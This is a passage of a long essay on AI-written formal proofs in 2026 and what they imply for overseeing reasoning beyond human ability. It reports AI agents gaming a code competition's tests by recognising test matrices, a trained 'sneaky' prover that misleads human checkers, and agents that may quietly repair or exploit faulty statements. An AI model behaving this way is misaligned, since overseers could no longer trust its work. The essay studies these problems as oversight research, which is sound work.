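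Kontorovich expects mathematicians to adopt formal proof when it saves them time. He defines a "formalization factor" as the time needed to discover and formalize a result divided by the time needed to discover it and write it up in the usual way. In September 2025 he put the factor at perhaps 10 or 100. Once it falls below 1, he expects nearly everyone to switch voluntarily, as they did around 1990 to LaTeX, the program mathematicians use to typeset papers. He thought Lean's libraries could be large enough for this in many core areas within five to ten years.

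The factor has already fallen a long way. Taylor had two papers in Lean within a month of starting, and Buzzard, introducing Taylor's account, said he would probably not have believed it in 2024. But using AI to formalize a paper after writing it adds a step, so the factor can approach 1 this way but never drop below it. It can drop below 1 only if working in Lean speeds up the discovery itself, for example by exposing a false lemma before a mathematician spends three weeks building on it. If the factor does drop below 1 and most mathematicians still publish unchecked proofs, Kontorovich will have been wrong about adoption.

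He also hopes that people will use each other's theorems as engineers use standard parts. As a graduate student, he was allowed to quote only one major result without knowing its proof. The volunteers who used Alpöge's Riemann proof to obtain Robin's inequality were already working this way.

### Can formal libraries catch up?

When Kontorovich wrote his article, he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems he cared about, because the definitions were missing. He thought mathematics and formal libraries were both growing exponentially, but mathematics at a faster rate. If so, the libraries would never catch up.

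Suppose there is an amount M of mathematics today, and libraries contain an amount L of it. After t years, the share that is in the libraries will be

(L ÷ M) × e^((ε − δ)t)

If δ is larger than ε, this share shrinks towards zero. If ε is larger, the libraries catch up after ln(M ÷ L) ÷ (ε − δ) years. The table uses invented numbers, with 2% of mathematics formalized at the start and mathematics growing at 5% a year.

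| Library growth (ε) | Share formalized after 10 years | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.6% | Never |
| 8% a year | 2.7% | 130 years |
| 30% a year | 24% | 16 years |
| 100% a year | All of it | 4 years |

So it isn't enough for ε to be slightly larger than δ. At 8% a year, the libraries are growing faster than mathematics, but they would not catch up within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

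Kontorovich hoped that AI would raise ε by translating existing mathematics, and in 2026 it did. Mathlib had roughly two million lines when he wrote. In October 2026, Axiom's AI agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Nine days later, the company released 16 million lines covering the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes this code as a library for other people and AI agents to build on, which is closer to what Kontorovich wanted than a proof of one theorem is.

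Lines of code exaggerate the progress, though. The Stacks code has over 2,000 lines per page of the original, or about 50 per line of text if a page has 40 lines. Kontorovich mentions 4 to 10 lines of code per line of text as the usual ratio. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank more than 200-fold within days, and much of the other AI-written code may therefore be padding too.

Pages of ordinary mathematics are a better measure. Together, Axiom's two projects cover at most 22,500 pages. Mathematicians posted 6,307 papers on arXiv in August, which is about 158,000 pages if the average paper has 25. Because the libraries started so small, they are growing much faster than mathematics in percentage terms, but the amount of mathematics outside them is probably still increasing. AI has also raised δ by helping people write more papers.

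#### Do machine-made definitions count?

Kontorovich once told Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind the AI system Gauss, that it is difficult to get formal statements right. Szegedy replied that it doesn't matter if the definitions are wrong, and asked, "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" He meant that mathematicians have always started with imperfect definitions and corrected them through use. In his view, someone will run into the mistake if a wrong definition is useful, and a useless one does no harm because nobody builds on it.

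Kontorovich was shocked, and still holds himself personally responsible for every formal statement he uses. One of his examples is that for any positive number x, however small, there is a natural number N with 1/N less than x. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 1/0 is defined as 0, so you can prove this by choosing N = 0. The statement is true but useless, as you would discover when you tried to use it to show that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approaches zero, because that argument needs N to be positive.

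That example supports Szegedy's view as much as Kontorovich's, since using the statement exposes the mistake. But the mistake is corrected only if whoever runs into it goes back and fixes the original. An AI agent that only needs its own file to compile might prove a second version and leave the bad one in the library, where someone else could cite it.

*Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) distinguishes verifying a result from making it a lasting part of a library. Machine-made definitions can count for verification once somebody has read the ones a theorem depends on. A lasting library needs more than this, because people who never read its definitions will rely on them. If only definitions reviewed by human experts count, Mathlib's size is the relevant measure. Taylor still described it as just over two million lines in November 2026, so ε may well remain below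 δ by that standard.

### From correctness to meaning

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, expect computers to take over more of the work of producing and checking deductive proofs. Mathematicians could then focus more on what Klowden and Tao call the "softer" parts of their reasoning, such as why a question is worth asking, what the evidence suggests before there is a proof, and which failed attempts led to the one that worked. Tao wrote the paper in March with Tanya Klowden, who studies art.

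They think these parts will be harder to automate. Developers can train a model on proofs because software can check whether each proof is correct. There is no such test for a good motivation, and there is little data to learn from because published papers leave out most false starts.

They also point out that mathematicians have adapted to computers before. The first proofs of the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, and the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, were controversial because nobody could check all the calculations by hand. In time, people agreed that such proofs should come with published code and that the computer's part should be separated into clearly stated lemmas. This brought mathematics a little closer to the natural sciences. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, takes the comparison further, arguing that mathematicians have been both telescope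 and astronomer and that AI is separating the two jobs.

A move towards meaning would suit mathematicians who think the profession rewards the wrong things. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls abandoning his most innovative preprint to work on a more tedious one, which used one of his definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. Settling the conjecture made his reputation, but he considers the definitions much better mathematics.

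The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. Nobody checked the Riemann proof line by line, and experts mainly contributed a formal statement written years earlier and explanations afterwards. But Rubinstein wrote a long guide to the proof with three AI tools, so AI is already helping with the explanations. If models learn to explain proofs and choose good problems as well as experts do, people will not keep this work simply because it is about meaning. Klowden and Tao accept that later systems might reach that level.

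For some years, experts may even have to spend more time checking that proofs are correct. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that experienced mathematicians notice in a bad argument before they find the mistake. AI-written proofs can be "odorless", as polished as a good paper whether or not the reasoning is sound. Most papers still don't come with a formal check, so a referee who can no longer rely on first impressions has to read more of the proof.

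### Unread proofs and limited attention

Klowden and Tao also warned of a flood of papers that are correct and new but give nobody any insight. Seven months later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call that release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that the cost of producing a proof has fallen to zero while the time people have to read proofs hasn't changed, so unread results will pile up and good ones will get lost among them.

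Their argument goes back to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which they wrote with Alan Perlis in 1979. At the time, some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct by formal methods. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis replied that a proof convinces mathematicians only after they have read, criticised, generalised and used it, and that nobody would do this for proofs of programs.

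AI has weakened the case against proving programs correct, because models will write dull proofs that no person wants to work on. In March, de Moura reported that a general-purpose AI had translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new code correct, which he said "was not expected to be possible yet". But DeMillo and Lipton are mainly concerned with mathematics, where they make three objections to machine-checked proofs.

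#### Specification

A formal proof is only as good as its definitions, and DeMillo and Lipton expect AI to produce flawless proofs about faulty ones. They illustrate the problem with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Euler had no precise definition that excluded these solids, and mathematicians needed about another century to find one.

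Their best objection is that a machine-checked statement may not match the theorem it is meant to express. For about one in eight of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, the code did not include the paper's main theorem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why software alone can't rule out such mismatches. To check by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question, you need a formal version of the question, and then you have to check that version too. The checking ends only when a person decides that some formal statement means what was intended.

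But DeMillo and Lipton go much further, saying that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never be settled, so formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". This was already wrong when they wrote it, since Fermat's Last Theorem had passed formal checking in September.

People also repair faulty statements while formalizing a proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI formalization of a result behind a famous theorem in quantum computing. The team had to repair some of the formal statements before it could complete the proof, and it used an AI prompt to compare the code with the original paper. Similarly, a Lean proof of Euler's formula for polyhedra would have failed until someone excluded shapes like the picture frame.

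*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends careful review and testing for statements that are too easy to fail in this way. The tests include fuzzing, in which a program tries many random inputs to see whether anything unexpected happens.

#### Regress

DeMillo and Lipton next ask who checks the checker. They list what they think a mathematician must trust: the language model, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained that a compiler can hide malicious code that nobody would find by reading a program. They also cite July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and warn that one undetected flaw in a shared library could make it possible to prove anything.

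Everything on the list belongs there except the language model, since the kernel checks the proof whoever wrote it. Independent kernels reduce the risk. The two bugs behind July's double failure were unrelated, though DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two kernels shared. If someone finds another bug, people can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel.

DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile. The three papers withdrawn the next day had no Lean code, so the episode supports formal checks more than it counts against them. DeMillo and Lipton are right that some trust always remains, but they need to compare formal checking with the alternative, which is often one referee who reads part of the paper.

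#### Utility

DeMillo and Lipton doubt that a proof is useful if nobody can read it, even if the definitions and the kernel are perfect. They say such a proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. In their view, a manuscript has a utility of "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

Learning only whether a conjecture is true can be valuable when thousands of papers depend on it, as with the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton reply that results which assume a conjecture remain valid whether or not it is true. That is correct, but we can't draw definite conclusions about the primes from a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis until someone proves the hypothesis or proves the theorem without it.

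Mathematicians can also learn to understand proofs that are unreadable at first, and they began working through the Riemann proof almost immediately. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and most of OpenAI's October papers have attracted far less effort. DeMillo and Lipton may be nearly right about obscure theorems that no other result depends on.

They propose a reasonable test. An AI company that thinks it has an important theorem should submit a single abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost all abstracts, and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. Some people already try to spare readers' attention. Cutts reports that Alpöge held back an AI-written draft of the Riemann proof because he considered it "slop" and thought it would be inappropriate to dump on mathematicians.

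The best evidence against DeMillo and Lipton's forecast would be mathematicians using ideas from the October papers in their own proofs over the next few years. Citing the theorems would not be enough, because people can do that without understanding them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2025 Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory, a body of number theory from the early twentieth century that still has no short proofs. A year later his student Edison Xie had nearly finished formalizing the "local" case. Buzzard later said that formalizing the harder "global" case had seemed like a fantasy in 2025. On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, including the class field theory it relies on.

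Buzzard was also leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how Anthropic formalized it first, using a 1995 account of the proof instead of the modern version he was working on. The theorem was the last one remaining on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof assistants that people had been working through for 20 years. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude did in 11 days what people had expected to take years.

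| Forecast or expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tim Gowers, 2000: in two to three decades, computers will hold helpful conversations about mathematics without being especially clever | Right about the timing, but by 2026 AI was solving famous open problems |
| Buzzard, 2025: formalizing global class field theory seems like a fantasy | An AI formalized what the unit distance disproof needed by June 2026 |
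| Kontorovich, September 2025: the Riemann hypothesis will probably remain formidable even for sophisticated AI | Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 months later |
| Kontorovich, September 2025: libraries could be large enough in many core areas in 5–10 years | AI-written libraries covered large areas within 14 months, but experts have not reviewed most of the definitions |
| Klowden and Tao, March 2026: AI could produce a flood of correct papers that give little insight | OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and few people hurried to read them |

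These experts mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Buzzard and Kontorovich knew Lean extremely well and were enthusiastic about it, so ignorance or hostility can't explain their errors. Kontorovich had even warned that his words would soon be obsolete. He gave no date for the Riemann hypothesis, but almost any date a reader could reasonably infer from "formidable" would have been too late.

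A handful of forecasts is too few to measure how accurate mathematicians are in general. People tend to retell the predictions that turned out most dramatically wrong, and someone who wrongly expected a breakthrough in 2024 is less likely to write about it. Still, anyone whose plans assume that AI won't do something for ten years should also plan for the possibility that it does so within a year.

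Forecasts about people have been more accurate. Klowden and Tao expected too many papers with too little insight, and Jason Rute expected in 2025 that human review would become the bottleneck for formal proofs. Within a few months, AI can get much better at proving theorems, but experts don't read any faster and hiring committees change slowly. DeMillo and Lipton's forecast about attention therefore deserves more weight than their forecast that formal provers will always fail.

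### The Leiden Declaration

Some mathematicians would rather influence the outcome than predict it. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) say they don't know whether or when AI will surpass people at well-defined mathematical tasks, but they argue that the future of mathematics "need not be something that happens to us". They worry that mathematicians will start to value whatever AI is good at.

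They want mathematicians to:

- adopt technology according to their own values, not those of the companies that sell it
- discuss with students what mathematics will be like if computers do much of the daily work
- teach more problem-posing, communication and criticism of supposed proofs
- build open academic software that doesn't depend on one company
- maintain a statement of ethical principles

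The last of these was already under way. Some of the roughly 60 participants at a conference in Leiden began drafting a statement in September 2025. A working group of 16 published it the following June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the declaration, as did an institute directed by Jeremy Avigad, which called the declaration's recommendations "intentionally modest".

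The working group asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, credit earlier work properly and provide formal proofs where feasible. It says human authors should remain solely responsible for correctness. The group wants professional organizations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to set standards for AI-produced results, which might require a human description of the main argument. It also wants companies to follow the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities.

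Companies have not fully followed the Declaration. OpenAI released its October papers on GitHub four months later, without peer review. The group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in such decisions. The share of mathematics papers disclosing AI use rose sharply between March and August. Individual authors may be more responsive to the Declaration than companies, or the increase may mostly reflect wider use of AI.

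The Riemann proof is the best support for Commelin and colleagues' position. A company produced the proof, but mathematicians had already built what they needed to judge it. The position would look much weaker if future proofs depended mainly on libraries that companies control and outside experts have never reviewed.

The Declaration lists 4,445 signatories, up from just over 130 at its launch, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*. HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* names Tao among its supporters, and The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* names Peter Scholze. So some people who have done much to promote formal proof share the concern.

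The signatures are a poor substitute for a survey. The total equals about 7.5% of the author names on mathematics papers from January to August, but some signatories work in other fields, and people who disagree had no way to say so. If anyone has polled a representative sample of mathematicians on these questions, the results are not well known. A useful poll would collect forecasts that people could later check, such as what share of new papers in 2030 will have formal proofs, and how many hours a referee will spend on a paper without one.

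## What does this mean for overseeing reasoning beyond human ability?

Mathematicians judged a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them had read in full. If the same approach worked in programming, medicine or AI safety research, people could supervise AI systems that reason better than they do in those fields. But most other fields share only a few of mathematics' advantages.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

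To judge the 60,000-page Riemann proof, people only had to understand a two-line statement and the definitions behind it. The kernel checked everything else, even though it was far less capable than the AI that found the proof.

Mathematicians also agree on what counts as a valid step. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers, contradict each other. Almost no mathematician expected this to be true, but nobody had to argue about Nelson's reputation or philosophy to settle it. Somebody pointed out a subtle flaw in his proof, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim.

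To use this approach in another field, people need four things:

- **A precise statement.** It has to be exact enough for a program to decide whether an argument proves it.
- **Human understanding of the statement.** Somebody has to know what it says and whether it is the claim they care about.
- **A trusted checker.** It has to be much simpler than the system that produced the argument, so that people can examine it.
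- **Independent reimplementations.** Other people have to build their own checkers, because any single one may have a bug.

Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that takes a few hours to run against a weakened version. You can check the attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret key and signs messages you chose. The post also discusses an attack on AES, a widely used cipher, which is harder to check because it only speeds up the work of breaking the cipher. A Lean proof can help, but an expert often has to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

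### Anthropic's lattice results

In November, Anthropic published a result of this harder kind. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so the US standards agency, NIST, has chosen replacements. Two of them are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both are secure only if no computer can feasibly solve certain problems about these grids, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position.

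*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results in four papers Anthropic released on 30 November. Rumours about the results had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older encryption system. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. All four came with Lean proofs.

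Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its verdict on the same day as the papers.

#### A faster attack that takes longer

The attack exploits structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. Let n be the size of each structured component and k the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

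n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n. It eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Cryptographers had expected the difficulty of these problems to grow much faster than this, so the theorem is a real surprise.

But the formula describes what happens as n becomes very large, and it leaves out constants that matter a great deal at ordinary sizes. The table compares two invented attacks, an old one that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new quasi-polynomial one that takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²) steps.

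| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack is faster than existing ones once n is large enough, but at n = 256 it is far too slow to be practical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256. Their stronger versions increase k but not n, which makes the attack even slower.

CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way. It used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, and no kernel checked that estimate. The missing check matters less than it might, because the attack would still be impossible in practice even if the estimate were too high by a factor of a trillion trillion.

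#### Who settled which question

Lean settled whether the formal theorems follow from the axioms, but people still had to check part of the mathematics. Richard DeMillo, who co-wrote *The Industrialization of Noise*, points out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness doesn't show that the Lean code matches every published claim, and he links to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's own repository. People needed experts to answer the practical questions.

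| Question | Who answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the formal theorems follow from the axioms? | Lean | Yes |
| Do they match every claim in the papers? | Someone has to compare them | The Lean check can't establish this |
| Can the attack break the standards at the sizes people use? | CIRG | No, by an enormous margin |
| Will somebody improve the attack? | CIRG | Probably, but perhaps not enough to matter |
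| Should organisations keep moving to the new standards? | CIRG and NIST | Yes |

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the theorem doesn't answer the third question by itself, because whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on details such as the number of components and the amount of random error that a system adds to its data. Ryan advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose their data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry. Ryan also thought NIST was best placed to decide what the result meant for the standards, and expected this to take weeks or months.

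Two days later, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to adopt those standards faster. Its statement contains no technical details, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Nobody outside NIST can therefore repeat its assessment in the way that anyone with the Lean files can repeat the formal check. CIRG at least published its running-time formula and explained why the attack doesn't threaten the current standards.

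Experts also drew opposite conclusions about the long run. Otto reports that the findings made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards, though the company still ranks them among the strongest available. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks the result should, if anything, increase confidence, because it shows that AI companies have been attacking these standards and this is the best they have found.

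Both reactions are reasonable, and which one is right depends partly on how hard the companies tried. If they spent months on every promising idea, their failure to find a practical attack is good news. If the model found this attack in an afternoon, a better one may follow soon. A proof covers only the attempt that worked, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put into each.

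#### Findings that outsiders can't check

In the same week, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies had reported them to the US government but did not say which systems were affected, so the public had no statement of the findings to read.

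Valsorda inferred from the wording of the government's advice that the 256-bit elliptic curves used in much of today's encryption were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. The secrecy is reasonable because publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers. But until the details are public, outsiders have to take the companies, the government and a few experts at their word, however good the proofs may be.

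### Software, science and AI safety research

Cryptography is close to mathematics, and the conditions are harder to meet further away from it.

| | Software | Empirical science | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | For some programs | Often, for a measured effect | Rarely, for the most important claims |
| People understand it | If the specification is short | Usually | They may disagree about what the claim means |
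| Trusted checker | A kernel, for code that someone has translated | Only for the calculations | Only for theorems and some code |
| Independent reimplementation | Fairly cheap | Repeating the study is slow and costly | Possible for experiments, but not for judgements about which research is promising |

#### Software

Software is the most promising of the three, because a program can have an exact specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method for proving that real cryptographic code is correct. Tools translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a library supplies the mathematical definition of what the code should do, and AI systems help prove that the translated code matches that definition. The kernel then checks the proof. People still have to trust the translation, a step that has no counterpart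 in pure mathematics, because a mistake there could produce a valid proof about a slightly different program.

Most programmers use tests instead of proofs, and tests are much easier to game. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined a competition from the summer of 2026 to write the fastest code for QR factorization, which splits a square matrix (a table of numbers) into two simpler matrices whose product is the original. Programs use it to solve large systems of equations. The organisers encouraged people to use AI agents, and one person made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. The winning code ran 107 times faster than the organisers' baseline, which used a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

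The top five entries had passed every accuracy test in the competition. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran them on 1,050 further test cases, using the competition's input generator and accuracy rules.

| Entry | Failures in the 12 scored tests | Failures in 1,050 further tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 (14.8%) |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 (4.4%) |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 (31.1%) |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 (0.3%) |
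| 5th place | 0 | 357 (34.0%) |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 |

If the 12 scored tests had resembled the later ones, the fifth entry would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Four of the five entries contained code that recognised the kinds of matrix used in the competition. One looked at four matrices from a batch and, if they matched a familiar pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

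The competition precisely specified what the code should do by setting two limits on the size of the errors, and experts understood both. But nobody had proved that the code stayed within those limits on every input. This is why Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library of such error bounds. An error bound applies to every input that meets its assumptions, so an AI can't get around it by recognising the test cases.

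A proof helps only if the specification covers what people want. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, an essay from January 2026, argues that formal code can still be sloppy, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use formal checks to teach AI to reason well. The compression library zlib, which an AI translated into Lean and proved correct, shows how easily a specification can leave something out. The obvious requirement is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it.

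Some tools built later in 2026 address part of the essay's complaint. Comparator, for example, catches hidden axioms and swapped theorems, and newer kernels make bugs harder to exploit. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* is more optimistic than the essay, and expresses the hope that easy formalization will make new results easier to evaluate and mathematics easier to trust. Events have mostly supported that hope for proofs of well-understood theorems. The essay's warning about bad specifications still stands, because no kernel can detect a missing requirement.

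Krentsel and co-authors, cited by Fountoulakis and colleagues, identify three circumstances in which this problem becomes easier: an authoritative document defines what the software should do, a stable formal interface limits what it has to handle, or an existing program shows how it should behave. Numerical code meets all three, while an app that helps people choose a medical treatment may meet none.

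#### Empirical science

Scientific claims can often be stated precisely, but no program can check them against the world. Software can confirm the statistics in the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, but not whether the patients in the two periods were similar. The closest equivalent to checking a proof with a second kernel is running a second study, and the Norwegian one required thousands of procedures and produced a different result.

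AI could also make checks that seem separate less independent. Klowden and Tao describe a project that used AI research tools to search the literature on open mathematical problems and posted the results on a website. The tools then began to treat the website's reports as an authoritative source, which made it harder to find anything the first search had missed. Two AI reviews of a medical question could likewise agree because both relied on the same earlier report. Mathematicians can recheck a theorem with a kernel that somebody else wrote from scratch, but a scientist comparing two reviews may not know that they share a source.

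#### AI safety research

Formal checks can help with some AI safety research, namely the parts that consist of theorems or ordinary code, but the central claims usually take neither form. For example, nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers everything a language model might say, so there is no theorem for a kernel to check. Researchers also have to decide which projects to pursue, often before anyone has run an experiment.

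*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can help with that decision. Models had to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% means about 55 matches, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The best model was therefore probably a little better than guessing, but the study can't rule out chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored lower. If the rerun used the same number of pairs, a score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck. Still, the rerun suggests that models did not get better at this task while they were improving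 rapidly at mathematics.

One explanation is that developers have no software to check a model's judgement of research proposals, only a limited number of expert opinions. Another is that some of the labels are wrong. Humans also disagreed with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, and a model with better judgement than the experts would sometimes do so too.

A model that is better than the experts can get the same score as one that is worse. In mathematics, people can usually tell the two apart by rechecking the answer, as happened with the Leipzig problems. To settle a disagreement about two safety proposals, somebody may have to carry out both projects and wait to see which turns out to be useful.

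### Training AI to write proofs that people can follow

If no kernel can check an argument, people could try to train AI to write arguments that they can check themselves. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They had found that a model trained only to get the right answer could write solutions that were harder to follow. They then trained models in repeated rounds:

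1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model acts as a "helpful" prover and earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The larger model also learns to act as a "sneaky" prover, which earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the next round begins.

The verifier became harder to fool. As training progressed, people who had only a short time to check each solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only a small model as the reader. They also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method had therefore also produced a model that was good at misleading people, which developers would need to keep out of ordinary use.

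The helpful prover gained clarity but lost accuracy, solving fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by separating the two jobs. One model works on finding the right answer, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker checker can follow it, without changing the answer.

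Mathematicians did something similar with the Riemann proof. Claude first found a proof that Lean could check, and Rubinstein then used AI tools to write a guide to it for people. This order works well because a bad explanation can't make the theorem false. But a translator can produce a clear argument that differs from the one that was checked, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes paper.

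The method is harder to extend to reasoning beyond human ability. Grade-school problems have known answers, so Kirchner and colleagues could check both provers' solutions. In research mathematics, a kernel could do this checking. In a field with neither an answer key nor a kernel, nobody can reliably tell the helpful prover from the sneaky one, and training might reward whatever people find convincing.

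Mistakes can also be hard to find in a long argument. Suppose an AI splits a false claim into a thousand plausible steps and even a second AI can't find the bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that one AI break the claim into smaller claims while a second estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest AI can win this debate without needing far more computing power than its opponent, provided small errors in the estimates don't change the main answer too much. Some arguments won't meet that condition. A formal proof avoids the problem because the kernel checks every step.

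### Is it enough to vet the statement?

One view is that experts would still provide the decisive check if they stopped reading most proofs and read only the statements. Whatever proof an AI found, the theorem would be accepted only if people agreed that the statement expressed what they meant. Experts could also read far more carefully, since they would have a page of definitions to examine instead of hundreds of pages of argument.

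Better tools could help people check formal statements against the originals. Google DeepMind's collection of formalized papers shows the original statements beside their Lean versions and lets readers click through the definitions. The beginner's guide by Liehr and colleagues compares an AI-generated statement with one that a person has edited.

The opposing view is that people who stop reading proofs will lose the ability to notice a wrong statement. Mathematicians often discover that a statement is wrong while trying to prove it. They get stuck, look for the reason and find a missing assumption. They may also become suspicious when a supposedly deep theorem has an easy proof. Klowden and Tao explain that a good proof shows which parts do the "heavy lifting", and a reader who knows where the difficulty should be will notice if it is missing.

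If an AI does the proving, people don't get this experience. Agents may repair a faulty statement without telling anyone, or exploit the fault to finish the proof. Software can look for some warning signs, such as a suspiciously short proof or an assumption that the proof never uses. But these signs are hard to find in millions of lines of code, and someone who knows the subject has to decide whether they matter. There is no direct evidence yet that people who vet only statements get worse at vetting them, but the studies of learners make this a reasonable worry.

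Another safeguard would be to have two experts write the formal statement independently and ask an AI to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. If one expert had mistakenly allowed a variable to be 0, the proof would fail and they would find out. This extends the idea of independent kernels to the statements themselves. It would not catch a misunderstanding shared by both experts, and it would take twice as much expert time.

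The first view is convincing for a statement like the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had written in Lean years before anyone had a proof, so nobody needed to read Claude's argument to know what it proved. The view is much less convincing when an AI has written both the proof and thousands of lines of new definitions, because people have no experience using those definitions.

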